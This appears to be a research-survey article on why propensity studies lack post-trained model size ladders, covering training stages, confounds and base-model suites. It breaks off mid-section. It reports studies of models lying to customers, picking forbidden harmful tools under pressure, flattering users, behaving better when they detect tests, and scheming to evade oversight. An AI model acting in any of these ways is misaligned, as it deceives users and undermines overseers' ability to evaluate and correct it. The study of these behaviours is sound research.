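# Open model suites and the missing post-trained size ladder in propensity research

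## Propensities, training stages and size ladders

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from tens of millions in the smallest research models to hundreds of billions or more in commercial ones. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting assistants differ in what they can do and in what they tend to do, such as how readily they flatter a user or say something false when doing so is advantageous.

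A tendency of this sort is a propensity, and researchers want to know how propensities change as models grow. Most experiments use small models, while the systems that worry people are large, so a finding at one billion parameters is of limited use unless somebody knows whether the behaviour strengthens or weakens in larger models. This requires a set of models that differ only in size. Such sets exist for plain text predictors but are much harder to find for assistants, because of how developers make assistants.

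### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Measurement needs stricter definitions. A capability is what a model can do when it tries to. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way when it is able either to do so or not to.

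*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) cast six frontier models as sellers and gave each one a full specification of the product, including its known defects. A scripted buyer asked five fixed factual questions, and a rule-based scorer marked each reply as accurate, misleading or false. When the instructions forbade manipulation, fewer than 5% of each model's replies were misleading or false. When the instructions allowed it, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 19%. Gemini had the specification both times and could have answered truthfully, so the 19% is its propensity to mislead a buyer when the instructions allow manipulation.

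A deception rate should be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. In the same sales task, product quality changed the rate about three times as much as the instruction did. Across five tasks, from bargaining to committee votes, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. A model therefore probably has no single "propensity to deceive" that holds across tasks.

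*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a benchmark that directly tests both abilities in the definition. A model plays a customer-service agent whose employer would rather not pay what a customer is owed. Before the conversation starts, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and only the cases it gets right count. It then works under either a business incentive that never mentions lying or an explicit order to deny the claim and invent a reason. With distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9.38% of cases under the incentive and 87.50% under orders, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53.12% and 85.94%. The two models are about equally able to lie, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro does it far more often unasked. Claude Opus 4.8 never lied in either setting, but a model may refuse an order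 to lie even if it is able to, so the rate of lying under orders is only a lower bound on the capability.

The entitlement check matters most when the models differ in size. Small models say false things because they do not know the truth. Even if honesty were constant across a model family, the larger models would say fewer false things, so counting falsehoods would make them seem more honest.

Capability can also affect the measurement because more capable models may be better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models tell a test transcript from a real conversation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a more capable one may look better behaved for that reason alone. How often models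 act on this recognition is a propensity, which the paper leaves aside as "a nascent measurement problem".

Propensities also need a different formal model from capabilities, because more of a capability never hurts on a task that needs it, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an agent gambles everything if it has too little risk aversion and never acts if it has too much. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the chance of success as a product of two S-shaped curves, one rising as the propensity passes a lower limit and the other falling as it passes an upper limit. If the upper limit is infinite, this reduces to the standard one-curve model of ability. Researchers studying the effect of model size have to specify the acceptable range of a propensity before they can judge whether a rising trend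 is good or bad.

### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model would do rather than what it can do. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a task and two tools that would complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The tool simulates the dangerous ability, such as breaking into a system or acquiring a restricted chemical, so the model only has to choose which tool to use and doesn't need the skill itself.

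The safe tool is designed to return an error on every call, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in the call. The model then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages that apply one of six kinds of pressure, such as time, money or the threat of replacement. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 scored 10.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool was given a harmless-sounding name, even though the warning about its consequences was unchanged.

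The two tools are described as equivalent, but in the simulation only the harmful one ever finishes the job. The score therefore measures how readily a model turns to the harmful tool when the permitted one fails, not how often it would choose the harmful tool in ordinary use.

Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025) reports on its results page a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general capability and its score. Size could still have a strong effect within each developer's range, because the models come from several developers whose different training methods could hide it. Llama 3.1 scores 66.5% at 8 billion parameters and 55.4% at 70 billion. Qwen3-8B scores 75.2% and Qwen2.5-32B scores 22.9%, a gap of 52 points, but these two models differ in generation and training as well as in size. These scores are not enough to determine how much of either gap is due to size.

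### One model through its training

The other differences are easiest to see by following a single model. OLMo 3 7B is a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) along with the finished model.

**Pretraining.** The model learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) splits this stage into a main run, a midtraining phase and an extension to longer documents. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) had to filter out such replies when they tested base models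 in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is the first stage of post-training, which covers all training after the base model. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but now on written answers to example prompts. The examples are formatted to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The resulting model answers when a user addresses it.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** Now the data are prompts with two answers each, one preferred and one rejected. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference. For either answer, let Δ be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the same quantity under the frozen copy. The loss for a pair is

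−log σ( β [ Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected) ] )

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β is a setting that governs how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer, relative to where it started.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** is the stage that produces the released assistant. The model attempts prompts with checkable answers, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the data for a smaller related model, OLMo 2 1B, which was trained first on a mix of mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, then on mathematics alone.

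Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so early differences carry over into later stages. In RLVR, the model being trained also generates the attempts it learns from (on-policy data), so two models of different sizes will train on different attempts even if every prompt and setting is identical.

### Which stage sets which behaviour

Refusal comes from post-training almost by definition, since a model that only predicts text has no request to decline and no role in which to decline it. It also seems to be a shallow change to the model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites evidence that ten harmful examples were enough to remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply.

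Flattery, which the literature calls sycophancy, is less tidy. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every stage of OLMo 3 7B, with these results in per cent:

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final (after RLVR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues back | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

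In OLMo 3 7B and two other models, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 85% of the final model's score on every test. Preference training, which is usually blamed, added little. Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled at the DPO stage. The two studies measure flattery differently, and that appears to be enough to change which training stage seems to produce it.

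*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours across 13 checkpoints. Every base model defers to a claim in the prompt ("I think the answer is B"), and base models already give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving up an answer after a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" is largely absent from base models but appears in every post-trained one. The 78.4% in the table's base column comes from a different test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In that test, the user replied with up to four escalating rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and another model judged the free-form replies.

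So post-training determines refusal and the habit of yielding to a bare objection, while deference to a stated claim comes from the base model. The assistant character depends on both stages. SFT gives the model its role but builds on what was learned in pretraining. Yao and colleagues cite work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that found an internal direction for sycophancy very early in OLMo 3's pretraining and found it again, unchanged, in the finished assistant. Researchers can therefore use a suite of base models such as Pythia to measure how some propensities vary with size, but not those that appear only after post-training.

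### Distillation

Developers often distill their small models from their large ones. The smaller model (the student) learns to copy the larger one (the teacher), either by imitating text the teacher generates or by matching the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The second method provides more information per token because it also shows the student which other tokens were likely. Both methods take less compute than putting the small model through the full training process.

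If the largest model in a family was trained with reinforcement learning and the smaller ones were trained to imitate it, size and training method change together, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. A small model's propensities may also come from the large one.

Tendencies can also pass between models through data that look harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examined preference pairs on neutral subjects, in which one model had written the preferred answers and another the rejected ones. The ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates predicted how sycophantic a student model trained on the pairs would be.

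### Scaling laws, and the wish for one about propensities

A scaling law is an equation that predicts some property of a model from its scale. The best-known one concerns loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions of the next token. In its simplest form,

L(N) = (c / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to data. Suppose α is 0.08. Ten times the parameters then multiply the loss by 10^−0.08, or about 0.83, whether the step goes from ten million to a hundred million or from ten billion to a hundred billion. On logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, so a developer can train a few small models, draw the line and read off the loss of a large one before paying for it. Some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

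Canale writes that "no comparable law exists for alignment." Canale's survey of reported trends finds that some risks grow with model size, some shrink and many stay flat, with most trends based on two to five sizes. Risks can move in opposite directions even within one model family. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images, one form of flattery rose from 72.4% to 95.3%, while reliance on shortcuts in the wording fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

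The most explicit call for something better is Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026). Apollo tests AI systems for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals, and it asks whether there are "scaling laws of scheming". Apollo gives three reasons for wanting such laws. First, a capable schemer would evade the tests developers run after training, so developers need to know beforehand which kinds of training produce schemers. Second, experts disagree about how likely scheming is, and most forecasts rest on theory or a handful of data points. Third, nobody has shown that any current remedy keeps working on much more capable models.

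Apollo Research acknowledges that this is a bet. It assumes that the pressure to scheme comes from the structure of training, chiefly reinforcement learning on long tasks, and would appear regardless of a particular model's details. The mixed results so far are a reason for doubt, although few of those studies isolated the effect of size well enough to be strong evidence either way. "Scale" can also refer to more than model size. In one of Apollo Research's two toy models, gaming the overseer spreads as models get larger, but in the other it spreads as training tasks become more varied, which a comparison of model sizes would miss.

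If the pressure does arise in reinforcement learning, studying base models cannot answer the question. The right tool is a post-trained size ladder. A size ladder is a set of models meant to differ only in size, and in a post-trained ladder the models have also all been through the same post-training. Anything other than size that varies between the models and could itself produce the observed difference is a confound.

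Checkpoints from throughout training are now plentiful. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) used 741 of them from 30 model lineages. Some developers also release every stage at several sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Although such a release resembles a post-trained size ladder, stages with the same name may differ in data, settings or teachers across sizes. Which public models, if any, differ only in size after post-training?

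## Deciding what must stay the same across sizes

Before checking particular model families, a researcher needs to know how much a difference in post-training can distort a size trend, and can calculate this with an exact formula. Defining "the same" post-training is harder, because several reasonable definitions contradict one another.

### How a difference in training becomes a trend in size

A propensity is a rate between 0 and 1, and a straight line drawn through rates eventually leaves that range. Researchers therefore often work with log-odds. For a rate p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), in units called logits, so 50% is 0 logits and 10% is −2.20. Suppose the log-odds of some behaviour in a model with N parameters are

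y = a + b·log₁₀(N) + c·P

where P is 1 if the model had different post-training from the others and 0 if it did not. The slope b is the effect of a tenfold increase in size, and c is the effect of the different post-training.

A researcher who doesn't know about P will fit a straight line to y and log₁₀(N). The least-squares slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of log₁₀(N). Substituting the expression for y splits that covariance into parts. The constant a contributes nothing, the size term contributes b·var(log₁₀N), and the training term contributes c·cov(P, log₁₀N). Dividing by the variance gives

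fitted slope = b + c · cov(P, log₁₀N) / var(log₁₀N)

Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the differences in training don't affect the behaviour or aren't correlated with size. Testing each model on more prompts does not reduce it, so a fit can have small standard errors and still be wrong.

The main Qwen3 models have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) the developers distilled all of them except the largest, so only that model had different post-training. With N in billions, the base-10 logarithms of the sizes run from −0.22 to 1.51 and average 0.69. Their squared distances from the average add up to 1.97, and the 32-billion model lies 0.81 above the average. Since P is 1 for that model alone, the ratio in the formula is 0.81 / 1.97, or 0.41. If size has no effect (b = 0) and the different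 training adds one logit (c = 1), the fit still gives a slope of about 0.41 logits per tenfold increase in size.

Suppose the five smaller models show the behaviour 10% of the time. The largest model, at one logit higher, shows it 23.2% of the time. A slope of 0.41 logits per tenfold increase in size implies that a model starting at 10% would reach 14.4% at ten times the size and 20.2% at a hundred times. The fitted line predicts about 25% at a trillion parameters, but the true rate at that size would be 10% with the small models' training and 23.2% with the largest model's. Logistic regression on the raw counts weights the six points differently and does slightly worse, with a slope of about 0.53 if every model answers the same number of prompts.

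The size of the error depends on which models are the odd ones out:

| Models with the different post-training | Fitted slope when the true slope is 0 and c = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.6B only | −0.47 |
| 4B only | −0.05 |
| 32B only | +0.41 |
| 14B and 32B | +0.64 |
| 8B, 14B and 32B | +0.75 |

A single model trained with a different recipe does little harm if it sits near the middle of the size range. A family that uses one recipe for its small models and another for its large ones is the worst case in the table, and it is a natural arrangement because distillation takes little compute.

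If the researcher knows about P, adding it to the regression removes the bias. But if only one model differs in P, c absorbs whatever is unusual about that model, which has the same effect as leaving it out. The slope then depends only on the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which excludes the most informative point.

Some published size trends mix models from different generations of post-training. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance to sycophancy rose roughly with the logarithm of size across five Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, but those models come from three generations of post-training. Its measure of resistance jumps from 2.59 for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 13.09 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the change in generation may explain as much of that jump as the change in size.

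P can also vary by degree. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open suite whose 0.9-billion-parameter model received no SFT, while the 3.7- and 7-billion models received 250 billion tokens of it, the 32- and 36-billion models 270 billion, and the 375-billion model 330 billion. The amount of SFT rises with size. If it rose exactly linearly with log₁₀(N), no regression could separate the effects of SFT and size, however many models the suite contained.

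### Five meanings of "the same post-training"

To keep P at zero, a researcher has to decide what must match across model sizes. There are at least five options, and each lets the researcher answer a different question.

| What stays the same | What may still differ | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data and number of steps | How much each model learns and changes | How do models of different sizes respond to identical examples? |
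| Settings, such as learning rate and batch size | Any data that the model itself generates | What happens if a developer runs an unchanged training script on a larger model? |
| The effort spent tuning settings for each size | The settings themselves | How do well-trained models of different sizes differ? |
| Reward reached | The amount of training | Among models that have learned the task equally well, does size still matter? |
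| Distance from the starting model | Steps and reward | How much does behaviour shift for a given amount of change in the model? |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a rate that suits a small model can harm a large one. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters over the same grid of settings. Most of their runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set. At the highest LoRA rate, 0.003, the larger models became unstable first, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to improve on its untrained baseline in 16 runs. A ladder that used that rate at every size would compare working small models with damaged large ones.

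This conflict is avoidable, at least for SFT with LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.001 was near the optimum at every size, and using it everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate for each case. However, they selected rates by loss and did not measure propensities. Two runs with the same loss could still differ in how often the model flatters.

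Holding a setting fixed does not keep it the same relative to model size. Canale trained Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with a single corrective recipe, which included an adapter of fixed rank. The adapter has up to 2% as many parameters as the smallest model but only 0.3% as many as the largest.

Tuning settings at one model size and reusing them at others can produce a false peak when results are plotted against size. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tuned a method for reducing misaligned behaviour on a 120-billion-parameter model. In the same family, the method did not work reliably at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion. A plot of those results would peak at 120 billion, most likely because the method was tuned at that size.

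Tuning every size separately avoids this but requires a score to tune on. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried eight SFT learning rates and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers. If the judge model rates agreeable answers higher, this could favour flattering models, and more so at sizes where the researcher tries more settings. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a study of proactive agents, kept one recipe at three sizes because comparing the strongest checkpoint at each size "would attribute a selection effect to scale". With the recipe fixed, the middle size fell below the line between the other two on one set of questions and above it on another, so the study claims no ordering by size.

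**Fixed data or a fixed procedure.** Preference data can also be on-policy, and then it differs between sizes as the attempts in RLVR do. For example, in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) built separate preference sets for their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, each including answers from a model of that size. A researcher could instead use one shared set for every size, but its answers might be typical of one model and very improbable for another, and the procedure would no longer be the one that developers use.

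Whether differences in on-policy data are a confound depends on the question. A developer chooses whether to distil the small models, but differences in on-policy data result from model size under a given procedure. They are part of the answer if the question is what happens when a developer scales up an unchanged procedure, but they must be removed if the question is how models of different sizes react to the same training data.

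**Equal steps against equal reward.** Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They define the test loss L as the share of problems that the model gets wrong, and found that it follows

log L = −k(N)·log X + E(N)

where X is the amount of training data, k(N) is the learning efficiency of a model of size N, and E(N) sets its starting level. Efficiency grows with size and levels off beyond about 32 billion. Solving for the data needed to reach a target loss L* gives log X* = (E(N) − log L*) / k(N), which varies with size through both E and k. Larger models generally need less data, so equal steps leave them with higher reward, and equal reward means stopping them earlier. Side effects differed as well. On logic puzzles,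 which were outside the training data, the larger models got worse. Propensities are often side effects of this kind, and a model that stops early has had less time to acquire them.

Sometimes models of different sizes have no reward level in common during training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% before this training began, while the best run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 58.0%.

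A shared target is also ambiguous, because it can mean the same final rate or the same proportional reduction. Canale measured the compute needed to bring false answers down to 10% and found that it grew with model size as N^0.09. When the target was half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57. A tenfold larger model thus needs about 1.2 times the compute by the first standard and 3.7 times by the second. The results differ because the larger models had less far to go to reach 10%. Before training, the rate of false answers was 53% in the smallest model and only 12% in the largest.

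**Equal distance.** The standard measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For replies written by the trained model, it is the average of

log(probability under the trained model) − log(probability under the starting model)

and it is zero if training has changed nothing. The starting model may be the base model or the SFT model, and a study has to say which.

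Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to track two models, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, as they trained against an imperfect reward model. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The scores it gave rose at first, then fell as training exploited the imperfect model's flaws, and they peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both sizes. This is a good reason to compare sizes at equal KL divergence. Comparing them at equal numbers of training steps would give a different match, because the 6-billion-parameter model had moved less far after the same number of steps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats this experiment as the closest empirical precedent for its own theory.

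Equal KL distance, though, only weakly guarantees that propensities have changed by a similar amount. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. Safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply is plausibly of the second kind. Gao and colleagues also found that different methods produce the same gain with very different amounts of KL, so matching KL distances does not make a distilled model comparable to one trained by reinforcement learning.

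No ladder can satisfy all five definitions. Fixed settings, with a learning rate that is safe for every model, are the simplest choice to defend for a claim about size itself. Tuning the settings for each size produces models closer to what a commercial developer would release, so it is better for forecasting. In either case, researchers who save checkpoints during training and record the reward and KL divergence at each one can use the same runs to compare sizes at equal steps, equal KL divergence, and, where the ranges overlap, equal reward. If the slope has the same sign in every comparison, the choice of definition matters much less.

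### Why one ladder gives the slope for one recipe

So far b has been a single number that the right design would reveal. It may itself depend on the recipe. Adding one term allows for this:

y = a + b·log₁₀(N) + c·P + d·log₁₀(N)·P

The slope is now b under one recipe and b + d under the other. A perfectly matched ladder measures one of these and provides no information about the other.

There are theoretical reasons to expect d to differ from zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, for a fixed reward, stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-reward answers that the model gives before preference training. This condition depends on the starting model, so it can hold at one size and fail at another under the same reward and settings. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026)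 hints at such a difference, since DPO raised sycophancy less in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. However, the 13-billion model is an OLMo 2 and the other two are OLMo 3, so the comparison varies generation as well as size.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from a questionnaire given to 206 open-weight models. One scale, from 0 to 1, measures how readily a model claims distress, loss of control and similar states as its own. Within families of a single generation, the score rose by 0.05 per tenfold increase in size among base models and fell by 0.09 among post-trained ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the opposite trends could partly reflect a difference in format, because the researchers restricted base models to valid numerical answers but questioned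 post-trained models through their chat templates.

Even if it does not, two explanations remain. The same training may act more strongly on larger models, which is the d term, or developers may train their largest models more strictly on this subject, which is the original confound, with P rising alongside N. Plisiecki and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The recipe clearly matters at similar sizes. Post-training lowered the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 0.47 to 0.08 but raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from the previous generation.

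Telling these explanations apart requires training every size with every recipe. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results on size and sycophancy and likewise concludes that separating size from instruction tuning "requires a controlled factorial". Two sizes and two recipes are enough to estimate d, but it takes more sizes to check that the trends are straight lines.

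Li built a partial grid of eight training methods and four model sizes, though it measured mathematical skill rather than a propensity. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 76.4% after SFT and from 38.7% to 85.8% after SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SFT was therefore more accurate at the smaller size and SimPO at the larger. Both methods started from the same models, but their slopes were about 1.5 and 3.4 in log-odds per tenfold increase in size. The comparison is imperfect because the 7-billion runs used LoRA and the main runs at smaller sizes did not, though the choice made little difference at 3 billion. Every run also began from a model that had already been through Qwen's own post-training. Still, testing only one of these methods would have given no sign that the other's slope was so different.

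A study can vary both factors without testing them in a grid. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varied model size and the amount of midtraining, each by more than a factor of ten. The effect was absent below a certain size and grew weakly with the amount. But the study varied the amount at only one size, so it cannot show whether a small model would have responded to more midtraining.

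Whether two slopes agree also depends on the units. With a slope of 0.41 logits, a recipe that starts at 10% reaches 14.4% after a tenfold increase in size, and one that starts at 50% reaches 60.2%. The slopes are identical in logits, but the rises are 4.4 and 10.2 percentage points. A study should choose its units before looking at the results.

### What to record for every model

The list below applies separately to each model, even to models that share a family name. "Unknown" is a valid entry, but readers should treat it as a possible difference. Any row whose entries change with size is a candidate for P.

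| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | The total for this model, and the number of distinct tokens if some of the data repeats |
| Data order | Whether every size saw the same text in the same sequence, and whether the learning rate decayed in the same way |
| Midtraining | The sources, the number of tokens, and whether the final model is an average of several runs |
| Teacher | Which model, if any, and whether the student learned from its text or its probabilities |
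| SFT data | The exact version, number of examples and passes, learning rate, and whether training adjusted all parameters or only an adapter |
| Preference data | The prompts, which models wrote the answers, which model or people judged them, and whether any answers came from the model in training |
| Reinforcement learning steps | Steps and attempts per prompt, the source of the reward, the reward reached, the KL divergence and its starting model, and how the developer chose the final checkpoint |
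| Chat template | The exact text and version, and whether the model reasons before answering. In a pilot by Plisiecki and colleagues, a base model gave usable answers about 5% of the time with a chat template and 50% with plain text |
| System prompt | The full wording, including any default that the template inserts when the researcher leaves the field empty |

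## Measuring propensities in base-model suites

Most of that record sheet stays empty for a base model, which has no SFT data, preference data or reinforcement learning, and usually no teacher, so none of these can vary with size. Only pretraining can, and several research groups have controlled it closely across whole suites of base models.

### Pythia, and what still varies in it

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the suite whose design later ones follow, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an English text collection, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each version, all models trained on the same batches in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes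 through the data. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps up to 143,000.

A researcher can therefore find the step at which a behaviour appears, list the text the model had been trained on by then, and repeat this at every size. Biderman and colleagues did this for arithmetic and trivia questions, counting how often the relevant terms had occurred by each checkpoint. After about 65,000 steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions about frequent terms. Smaller models largely did not, even though they had been trained on exactly the same text, so exposure cannot explain the difference.

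By the definitions in the previous section, Pythia fixes the data and the number of steps. Several other things change with size:

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Learning rate | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 0.0010 | 4,300 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 0.0003 | 730 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 0.00016 | 107 |
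| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 0.00012 | 25 |

The last column matters most. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. The 12-billion-parameter model is close to that, while the 70-million-parameter model was trained on about 200 times as much text as the rule suggests. Very small models can get worse under such long training. In a later extension of the suite, which went down to 14 million parameters, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size below 410 million. Comparing final checkpoints may therefore mean comparing small models that are getting worse with large ones that are still improving.

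The checkpoints only partly solve this, because models compared at the same ratio of tokens to parameters can be at different points in their learning-rate schedules. The 70-million-parameter model reached 25 tokens per parameter around step 830, before its learning rate began to decay, whereas the 12-billion-parameter model reached that ratio at the end of its schedule.

A model's size depends on whether its parameter count includes embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers. Embeddings make up most of the smallest Pythia model, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out. Without them, size grows about 600-fold from the smallest model to the largest instead of 170-fold, so the slope between those two models is about a fifth lower per tenfold increase in size. The choice makes little difference among large models, but a study that combines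 Pythia with another family has to use the same count throughout.

### How much differs between two runs of the same model

Pythia has one run per size and data version, so a researcher cannot tell an effect of size from random variation between runs. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run had a new random seed, which changed only the starting parameters and the composition of the batches.

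Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two runs always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. κ between seeds settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, that means two runs of the same model choose the same option only about 62% of the time.

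Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers whose loss spiked during training. Anyone with only one of those runs would have seen a dip at the top of the size ladder and might have based a theory on it. The tests of gender bias, which are the closest thing to propensity measures in the study, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and poorly written tests rather than real differences between the models, but a single run would be hard to interpret under either explanation.

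Data from these suites can need a lot of screening. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) drops any run whose loss on recent text is clearly above the median, which leaves all ten runs at 70 million parameters but only eight at 410 million and six at 14 million. It also uses a second seed of an older 6.9-billion-parameter model. Repeat runs are rare at that size, where propensities start to be interesting.

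If the standard deviation of a rate due to the seed alone is 2 percentage points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, however many prompts each model answers. The standard deviation due to the seed is a guess for Pythia models above 410 million parameters, which cover most of the suite's size range.

### Later suites

Pythia is still in use, but it is ageing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared three of its sizes with newer families, though it left out models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. Pythia's training dataset, the Pile, is no longer distributed following copyright complaints, and its 300 billion training tokens are few by current standards. Each newer suite allows something to vary that Pythia held fixed.

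DataDecide varies the pretraining corpus to test whether small runs can predict which data mixture will work best in a large one. It has 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, according to *DataDecider*, an Ecosyste.ms listing of code that implements the method. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a similar grid, open-sci-ref, with four sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, eight datasets and training runs of 50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. A researcher could use either suite to check whether a size trend holds when the pretraining text changes.

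Gemstones, by McLeish and colleagues, varies width and depth, which addresses the irregularity in the table above, where Pythia's 1.0-billion model has fewer layers than its 410-million one. The small OLMo ladder of Bhagia and colleagues increases parameters and tokens together to forecast the scores of larger OLMo models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is better designed for separating the effects of parameters and tokens. For each of three architectures, it crosses seven sizes with five ratios of tokens to parameters, from 10 to 160, so a regression can estimate each effect. It fits its trends only to checkpoints whose learning rate has finished decaying.

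The most important new suite for this subject is Delphi, from Marin, a project that develops models in public. It measures scale in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, this is approximately

C = 6ND

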